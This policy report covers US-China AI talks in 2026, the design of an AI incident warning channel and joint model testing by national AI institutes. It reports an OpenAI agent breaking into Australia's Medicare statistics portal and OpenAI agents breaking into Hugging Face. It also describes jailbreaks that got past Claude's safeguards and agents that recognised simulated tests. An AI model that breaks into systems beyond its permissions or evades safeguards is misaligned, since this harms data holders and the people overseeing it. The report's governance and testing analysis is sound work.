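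China has neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's account, but Xi's remark about human control is consistent with it. In May the positions were reversed, and Beijing announced an agreement that Washington had not confirmed. Each government may be publicising only the parts of a conversation that it likes. Of the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, only the one in Washington produced matching texts on AI, so those texts are the safest guide to what the two countries have accepted.

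Trump and Xi also held a summit with Vladimir Putin that ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, according to a headline in Ng's newspaper. The meeting was an opportunity to bring Russia into the Lima statement, as Sun Chenghao of CISS had suggested in May, but the headline gives no sign that they did.

### The November round and the meeting in Miami

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting, named the participants or published a summary by early December. Bessent's speech suggests that the Americans expected some of the exchange to happen in Shenzhen, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as the round. Officials may also have met privately on the sidelines. But the leaders could not have compared testing methods in a few minutes, and there is no public evidence that anyone else did.

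Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. The main unfinished business is trade. AsiaOne expects the leaders to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. Press reports on the plans do not mention a session on AI. Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding has a text yet. If the summit ends without a text for either, the dialogue will have produced little beyond the September announcement by the start of 2027.

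### Divided bureaucracies

Asia Society argued in June 2026 that distrust was only part of what made talks between the United States and China on frontier AI difficult. Such talks need people who can evaluate a model, judge its effect on national security, foresee the consequences for industry, conduct diplomacy and get a decision from top leaders. In both governments, these people work in different parts of the government, and nobody has clear authority over all of them. When leaders endorse a dialogue under these conditions, Asia Society wrote, the result is "a channel rather than a process".

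U.S. agencies are still competing for control of AI policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director made what Asia Society calls a "major power play" to lead on frontier models, although its main work is defending networks. The Treasury took charge of the China talks because they grew out of Bessent's trade negotiations, but it has few staff to work on them. Officials also change with each administration, so the next American delegation may have to start again.

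China's foreign ministry represents the country abroad but lacks the rank to direct the industry ministry, the internet regulator or the armed forces. He Lifeng has more power, since he oversees finance and trade talks and has influence in the state planning agency. But the internet regulator, which approves generative AI services before their public release, answers to a Communist Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position. A promise about model testing would therefore need the support of officials the Americans may never meet.

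Events since June partly support this analysis. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while the Treasury was preparing a dialogue with China, the country the rules target. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over AI chips, though he later played down their differences. However, Bessent credited Trump with taking a "very firm line" on chips, so the tightening may have been deliberate policy rather than the result of poor coordination.

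The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed in May to create, has moved faster than the AI talks, despite involving the same two governments and much of the same distrust. Ng reported that it began work in September and held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, and that its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards. Trade officials already had counterparts and decades of practice, which AI officials lack, but cutting tariffs on farm goods also doesn't threaten anyone's security. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the delay on AI comes from bureaucracy.

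Asia Society acknowledges that distrust and competition remain fundamental. Authority may also be divided because the dialogue is a low priority, since either president could appoint a lead agency at any time. If both governments named their technical counterparts and the dialogue still stalled, distrust would be the better explanation. Neither has done so yet, and Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years.

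### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

China and the United States have reached a technology agreement before, but it did not last. In the summer of 2015, the Obama administration prepared sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate. During Xi's state visit that September, the two governments pledged not to steal trade secrets online and set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue.

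At first the pledge seemed to work. In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the fall had begun more than a year before the pledge. FireEye mentioned other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and an American indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014.

The ministers met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a new one, which was held once, in October 2017. By then relations were worsening over trade. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said publicly that China was violating the agreement, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against companies. China denied the accusations.

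Intent was hard to judge partly because both governments still allowed spying for national security, and outsiders could rarely tell who would use a stolen file. The military understanding that Bessent described has a similar weakness, because a satellite can photograph a drone but can't show whether an officer approved its target.

China also had less to gain by keeping the pledge once the United States had imposed broad tariffs for other reasons. It had agreed under threat of sanctions and in the hope of a successful state visit. The pledge still had some value, since even a two-year lull would have saved companies a good deal. An AI agreement could also be worth having even if it lasted only two years, provided that negotiators used the time to build something more durable.

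### The talks China suspended in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded within days by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and the fight against illegal drugs.

In a dispute over Taiwan, China's government suspended unrelated work with the United States on climate and drugs because Americans valued it and would notice the loss. This is awkward for supporters of an AI dialogue, because the more they tell Beijing that the talks matter, the more Beijing stands to gain by suspending them.

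The military talks were still suspended when the two countries next needed them. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The United States had also interrupted contact by postponing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing over the same balloon. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore the military talks. Defence officials met in January 2024, but the regional commanders did not speak until that September, 25 months after the suspension.

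A crisis over Taiwan could interrupt the AI dialogue again. In its report on Shenzhen, Xinhua placed Xi's warning to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan directly after his remarks on AI. Diplomats cannot fully protect the dialogue from such a crisis, but the two governments could agree in writing to keep the incident channel open when other contacts stop.

### Choices for negotiators

**Which ministry should lead?** Diplomats know how to draft a text, but in Geneva China's foreign ministry could not speak for the agencies that regulate Chinese AI. Arms control officials would suit the military questions, but Asia Society doubts that they would suit talks about testing and releasing commercial models, where companies have a lot of money at stake. Bessent and He can reach their presidents, so they are well placed to conclude an agreement but not to run it from week to week. Each needs a deputy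 who works on AI full time and has the authority to call in other agencies.

Linking AI to the trade talks has helped so far, because the trade negotiators already met regularly and could add AI to their agenda. But the link also means that a collapse of the trade truce in January could end the AI dialogue. Easier subjects also tend to take priority in a crowded meeting. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with something like agriculture because it would show results sooner. A sensible compromise would be to let the trade negotiators launch the AI dialogue and then give it its own meeting schedule.

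Negotiations need both leaders and working groups. A president can settle a principle in one sentence, as in Lima, and a coming summit gives officials a deadline. The four summits planned in 2026 have given them more deadlines than usual. But presidents are less good at defining terms, and an undefined term can cause problems, as the word "involved" illustrates. Leaders therefore need working groups to specify what their promises mean. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Associated Press that the September emphasis on working-level contacts seemed intended to make stability more durable. This is right in principle, but China suspended such contacts in 2022, so working groups need the leaders' protection.

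The American testers at CAISI and the members of China's safety network, CnAISDA, are the obvious people to supply the technical knowledge. Asia Society writes that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety experts, even when both attended the same international meetings. It recommends watching whether China's delegation includes Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. His presence would suggest that Beijing wanted a technical discussion.

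The experts would also need material they can legally discuss. China could start with its published AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and grades risks by severity. The American equivalent is harder to discuss because it is a classified test of models' hacking abilities, created under an executive order of June 2026. The government uses the test to decide when to ask to examine a model before release. An American delegate could say that the test has a threshold, but not what the threshold is.

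Access to models is another sensitive point. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington tend to hear this as a request for American technology. A first technical meeting could avoid the problem by having each side describe how it tested one of its own published models. Developers would have to help, since they know their models best, but American companies might hesitate to explain their methods in front of Chinese competitors. CAISI could present the methods for them and leave out anything they wanted to keep secret.

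## Setting up a warning channel for AI incidents

An incident channel is an agreed line on which one government warns another of a serious event involving an AI system. Its main purpose is to stop the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Baptista and Chen (2026) write that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible. Incidents outside military networks are also dangerous. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) points out that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

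The idea of a hotline for AI incidents predates the agreement the United States and China reached at their Washington summit in September 2026 by at least two years. In June 2024, christian.r's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* argued for one. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* also reports experts' proposals, including a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

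### What a channel needs

Most of what is known about the design comes from American officials. Before the summit, they proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). In November, Scott Bessent described a direct channel for promptly reporting serious incidents involving either country's models, according to Newsroom America's summary of his speech, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China has confirmed the channel but none of these details, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel.

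| Element | What the two sides have to settle | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count as incidents | No definition; Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models |
| Severity threshold | How serious an event must be | The American proposal of "national security events"; no Chinese answer |
| Contact | Who sends and receives alerts at any hour | No agency or staff named |
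| Authentication | How the receiver knows an alert is genuine | Nothing |
| Time limit | How soon the sender must act, and from when | Bessent's word "promptly"; no deadline |
| Minimum content | What every alert must include | Nothing |
| Rules on use | Whether the receiver may publish or act on the information | Nothing |
| Procedure afterwards | Who replies, asks questions and closes the case | Nothing |

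Unlike the 2015 pledge on cyber theft, the definition of an incident that requires an alert should not depend on intent. It could use events that both governments can observe, such as an AI system entering computers in the other country without permission. The definition would then apply whether the system had malfunctioned or a criminal was using it. Open-weight models are harder to cover. If a gang in a third country attacked an American hospital with a Chinese open-weight model, China might not know about it, and it is unclear whether Bessent's description would require an alert.

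The most serious incidents need the fastest warnings, so thresholds and deadlines should be set together. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Those limits suit reports to a regulator but are far too slow when an AI system is still inside a power grid. The two governments could require an immediate alert for an active threat to critical infrastructure or nuclear command, an alert within a day for other break-ins, and a periodic summary of near misses. Deadlines should run from the time someone has good reason to suspect an incident, because confirming one can take weeks.

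**The contact** should be a permanently staffed office, since the Geneva channel of 2024 ended when its American staff changed. Al-Sayed describes a possible model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff exchange short messages in fixed formats around the clock. In 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to also use the centres for urgent questions about cyber incidents, so the American centre would be an obvious place to receive Chinese alerts. China would have to choose its contact from the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and several other agencies that took part in the Geneva talks.

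Authentication matters more now that AI can imitate a minister's voice. A forged warning could persuade a government to shut down its power grid. The offices at each end of the channel could exchange codes in advance and confirm every urgent alert over a second line.

An alert can be brief. The receiver needs to know what happened and when, which systems are affected, whether the AI is still active, how to stop it, how certain the sender is and whom to call. The sender can leave out the model's design and most of its methods.

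Rules on use would specify whether the receiver may publish an alert, pass it to allies, or cite it when imposing sanctions. A sender that expects sanctions will hesitate to report.

The procedure after an alert would include an acknowledgement within minutes, a call between technical staff, regular updates and a message closing the case. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

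Even a fully designed channel would rely on goodwill, because neither side can force the other to send an alert or check that it has sent them all. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other.

### Three earlier arrangements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter link in August 1963. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully. Each also supplied the other with coding tapes through its embassy, and operators sent test messages every hour. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft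 were heading towards the ship, before Soviet forces could draw their own conclusions. A warning channel for AI incidents should also use written messages and be tested constantly, so that nobody has to work out the procedure in a crisis.

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours after the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow made a short announcement that evening. By September, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China belong. The convention settles many questions that remain open for the AI channel. A state must notify others "forthwith", keep a contact point available at all times, and report the time, place, nature and likely cause of the accident. The recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it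 in confidence. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

The nuclear convention's weak point is its threshold. It covers releases that cross or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, but it does not define that significance numerically. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no state reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. An AI agreement therefore needs a trigger that leaves the sender of a warning little room for judgement. It will still be easier to evade than the nuclear convention, because an AI agent leaves no physical trace like the ruthenium for other countries to measure.

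The US-China Defense Telephone Link, agreed in 2008, failed for a different reason. Kimmel recalls that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on it during the balloon incident of February 2023, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. Because refusing a minister's call can be a political protest, duty officers should be able to receive and acknowledge a written alert without a minister's approval.

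### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

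| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia's inbox for public security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
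| 15 September | The staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| By 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Three other government systems may also have been affected.

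With a working system of alerts between governments, OpenAI would have told an American agency, which would have told its Australian counterpart, which would have told Services Australia. If OpenAI and the American agency had each taken no more than a day, Australia would have known by about 14 August, four weeks before the email. The break-in was already eight weeks old by then, and only closer monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened that first delay.

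OpenAI does not seem to have had a clear legal duty to start this chain. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. But the law's definition of loss of control requires death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably did not qualify. California may pass reports to the federal government, but the law has no provision for warning other countries. Al-Sayed notes that companies share models with the federal government voluntarily. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its data-breach rules mainly apply to the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

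The American government also had no published agreement to warn Australia of AI incidents. The US-China channel would not have helped, because it covers only those two countries. Widening it could meet resistance in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But the lack of a formal agreement probably did not delay the warning. Australia and the United States are close intelligence allies, so an American official who knew about the breach could easily have called an Australian counterpart.

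A channel between governments therefore fails at the first step if the developer doesn't report the incident. If OpenAI had told Washington only on 10 September, even the best channel would have alerted the prime minister's office just nine days sooner. Al-Sayed goes further and calls a channel modelled on the nuclear centres pointless without state regulation of AI companies. She is right that the people who know most about an incident usually work for a company, but her conclusion is too strong, since governments could still use the channel to ask questions and to report what their own agencies detect. American negotiators seem to have noticed the problem, since Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that they intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

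China may be better prepared for this step. Since November 2025, its rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. However, the rules were written for damage to an operator's own network, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign network might not consider itself covered.

The email also shows why it matters who receives an alert and what form it takes. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to an address for members of the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. An alert in a fixed format, sent to a national duty office, would have been harder to overlook. Officials in Canberra then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Rules on use should settle this kind of dispute in advance.

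### Hugging Face and the problem of attribution

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to press reports quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Nonzero also cites Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, as saying that people would have treated the break-in as "cyberwarfare" had the model been Chinese. Both companies were based in the United States, and no government had to decide whether to retaliate.

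Suppose instead that a Chinese company's agents had broken into Hugging Face by accident. The Chinese government could not send an alert until the company noticed the break-in, but the US government would already be looking for a culprit. The channel therefore needs a second type of message for the victim's government to ask whether the other government knows anything about an attack. This message would include times, network addresses and other traces that developers could compare with their records. The other government could answer yes, no or not yet known, with a deadline for an update.

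A government could also attack deliberately and then blame a runaway agent. The receiver can test such a claim by asking for information that would help stop the attack, such as which accounts and servers the agent is using. A government that has had a real accident has good reason to share this, whereas one that is spying would lose its access by doing so. The test can fail, because an attacker that already has what it wants loses little by cooperating. A denial is also hard to check, especially if the attacker used an open-weight model that its developer cannot monitor.

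### Objections to sending alerts

One objection is that alerts reveal weaknesses. Telling Beijing that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese ministry's network shows how capable the agent is and how badly its developer contained it. American spies might also prefer that China not fix the vulnerability. A short alert about effects and remedies limits what the receiver learns, and the victim may find much of the rest in its own records. This does not fully answer the objection for military systems, and governments will probably exclude many incidents involving them, as the nuclear convention allows for incidents involving weapons.

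Silence may also look safer for the sender. Suppose the embarrassment of admitting an incident would do a government 2 units of harm, and being caught hiding it would do 10. With these invented numbers, silence does less expected harm unless the chance of discovery exceeds 1/5. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for 83 days, so that chance may be low for quiet intrusions. Governments can encourage reporting by promising not to impose sanctions over incidents that the other side reports promptly. They can also require developers to keep records of what their agents do, which makes hidden incidents more likely to come out. Neither measure would persuade a government that expects never to be caught, but the sender also has to consider what the victim might do if it believes the incident was a deliberate attack.

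The third worry is that a false alarm could escalate. A warning that an agent may be inside the power grid could lead the receiver to disconnect power stations or put its forces on alert. If mistakes were frequent, duty officers would also learn to ignore the channel. Senders can reduce both risks by stating how confident they are, marking early alerts as provisional and quickly withdrawing any that prove wrong.

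False alarms also happen when a warning doesn't get through. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. The two governments using an AI warning channel could look for such gaps by sending each other mock alerts and timing how long they take to reach the people who would have to act.

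## Testing models jointly across national institutes

In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. The American institute found that the model got 96.4 per cent right, while the Singaporean institute found that it got 89.9 per cent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. The gap came from differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write while reasoning. After a correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent.

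In joint testing exercises, several institutes evaluate the same model by an agreed method and compare results. They do this partly to find scoring errors early, because a six-point error would matter a great deal if a government's decision about a model depended on the score. The Network held three of these exercises in 2024 and 2025.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
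| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | Results published July 2025 |
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models running as agents |
| Tests | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
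| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Main result | Scores up to 9 points apart on one benchmark | Acceptable answers: 85% and 74% on average | Passes on fraud and data leaks: 46% and 23% on average |

### Running a joint test

The institutes begin by agreeing on a risk and on what counts as failure. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists five risks for the second exercise: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (wording a prompt to get round a model's safeguards). The third exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers interpreted some of its tasks differently, disagreeing, for example, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising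 it. It is better to settle such cases before anyone has seen the results.

Next the institutes collect test items, mostly from public benchmarks, and adapt them. To test agents, they turned questions like "how can I do this" into orders like "do this for me" and wrote simulated tools for the agents to use. Translating the tools was harder than translating the questions. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety.

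Laws differ between countries too. In the second exercise, Canadian testers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's work no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

The testers also fix the settings, including the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), the token limit and the exact instructions. They then run the tests, though not always in parallel. For most of the second and third exercises, Singapore ran all the tests and sent the outputs to the other institutes for grading. Australia and Japan repeated part of the second exercise on their own systems, and in the hacking tests Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran their own trials. Where only Singapore ran the tests, agreement among the institutes is some evidence about their grading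 but little evidence about whether another team would have got the same outputs.

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so the institutes had another model judge them and asked native-speaking annotators to check its judgments. In the third exercise, Singapore kept these judgments off the main worksheet to avoid influencing the annotators. Finally, the institutes compare scores, code and logs, and look for the cause of any difference.

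### What the disagreements taught

Some differences in scores came from the institutes' methods rather than from mistakes. In the first exercise, the three institutes also used a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions, so they came closer to its best performance. For dangerous abilities, the best performance is usually what matters, since an attacker will make the same effort. The gap also shows that an institute that wanted a model to look harmless could easily get a low score by putting little effort into the test.

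In the second exercise, safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English. Jailbreaking was the worst category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

The AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. It often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One model, when asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the human grader did not. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists subjective grading, imperfect translation and the limits of automated evaluation among the exercise's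 results.

The scores for agents were much lower, but they are harder to interpret because an agent could fail through incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. On a harmful task an agent passed by refusing, while on a harmless one it had to do the job safely or ask for missing details. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of harmless tasks because they couldn't use the tools. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task and only partly finished it. The Canadian testers concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than safer, and they expect safety in Farsi to get worse as models improve.

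The sample was also small enough, at 156 tasks, that chance alone can shift a pass rate of 40 per cent by nearly 8 points either way, so the slight overall advantage of English means little. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the two AI judges disagreed with humans about 23 and 28 per cent of the time. A few agents also wrote as if they knew the situation was simulated. One made up an identity for a social security application, then advised the user to run "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

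For the hacking tests, the institutes gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each of 119 challenges. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Raising the temperature lowered one model's performance, but the report contradicts itself about which. The detailed analysis identifies Model E, whose average score on one benchmark fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the key findings and AISI's summary identify Model F. The detailed figures are probably right, but outsiders can't check by repeating the test because the models are anonymous.

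Broken tests were a larger problem. The instructions for one challenge told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, so the faults do not explain every failure. But such faults lower the score, which in a test of hacking ability can make a model look safer than it is.

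### From San Francisco to Seoul

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It first met in San Francisco on 20 November that year, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Network published the agent exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

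The American institute, now CAISI, helped lead the first exercise but did not join the other two, although the hacking tests used its published version of one benchmark. It then hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where they replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and focuses mostly on trust and adoption. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, promised in February that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

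The Trump administration would probably find it easier to stay in a group that sticks to measurement. But a government cannot tell from measurements alone when to worry. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points members agreed on after San Diego, such as stating an evaluation's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. The members did not settle whether evaluators should use a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm.

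The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first best practice document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for independent testers who use existing benchmarks. It advises them to:

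- define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and avoid tests that are too easy to separate the leading models or that models may have seen in training
- grade every model by the same criteria, but vary the instructions if the aim is to find each model's best performance
- keep the items used to improve the instructions separate from those used for the final score
- check AI judges against human graders on a sample of answers
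- keep full logs, including the model version, provider and settings
- read transcripts for cheating, faults and signs that a model has recognised the test.

Most of this advice would have prevented a problem in one of the exercises. The rule to use separate items for tuning and for the final score is the hardest for small tests to follow. The document suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. In the agent exercise, that would have left 31 to 47 tasks per language for the final score, and chance could have moved a score by 14 points or more either way. The document calls these percentages a rule of thumb, however, and says the absolute number of items matters more.

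More importantly, it doesn't cover how to interpret results, how to test safeguards by attacking them, or how likely a model is to misbehave. It also excludes agents, except to note that many of its practices apply to them and refer readers to other guides. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. Members plan to give agents particular attention next.

Individual institutes have also written about the open questions. The French institute advises testers with few resources to ask first which decision a result would inform. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, favours as much openness as possible. According to AISI, it makes exceptions for CBRN and cyber test data and for methods of breaking safeguards, the areas where governments most need to compare tests.

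### Access before release

The models in the first two exercises were open-weight and had been public for months, so no institute needed permission to test them. Those exercises also could not have warned a government about an unreleased model. To give such a warning, testers need the developer to let them use a nearly finished version while there is still time to change it or delay the release. Testers also learn more if the developer switches off some safeguards, because otherwise they may see only refusals.

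Britain's AI Security Institute began joint testing with its American counterpart under a memorandum between the two countries of April 2024. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024 respectively. American testers got past most of Claude's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, and o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model they tested.

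These arrangements were voluntary, and developers could also deal with each government separately. The American government has since expanded its own access to models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the United States announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

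### The dispute over British access

American officials began to control who else could use new models that summer. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a "rare Commerce Department directive". CNBC later reported that the government was approving the lists of organisations given early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

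In September 2026, Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute and said the model was available only to some American organisations. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report from 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the policy applied to every new frontier model because the developers are American. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

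The stated aim, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This has some merit, since a model that finds unknown software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, and its testers are a small part of the risk. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. The argument is also weak for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models that Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) connects with the request. The companies launched all three on 22 September, before the request became public, so by then it was too late for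 Britain to test them before release.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the Telegraph's account that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. It is therefore unclear whether American testers still go first, or whether Britain would get any notice before losing access again.

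Bloomberg calls the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but neither its budget nor its expertise guaranteed access. An institute in a country without leading developers depends on permission from the country where they are based. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. Britain could legally require testing before a model is sold there, but a developer might then launch late or not at all, and the law would not override an American order. Diplomacy apparently worked within three weeks. An institute with less to offer Washington, such as Kenya's, might have waited much longer.

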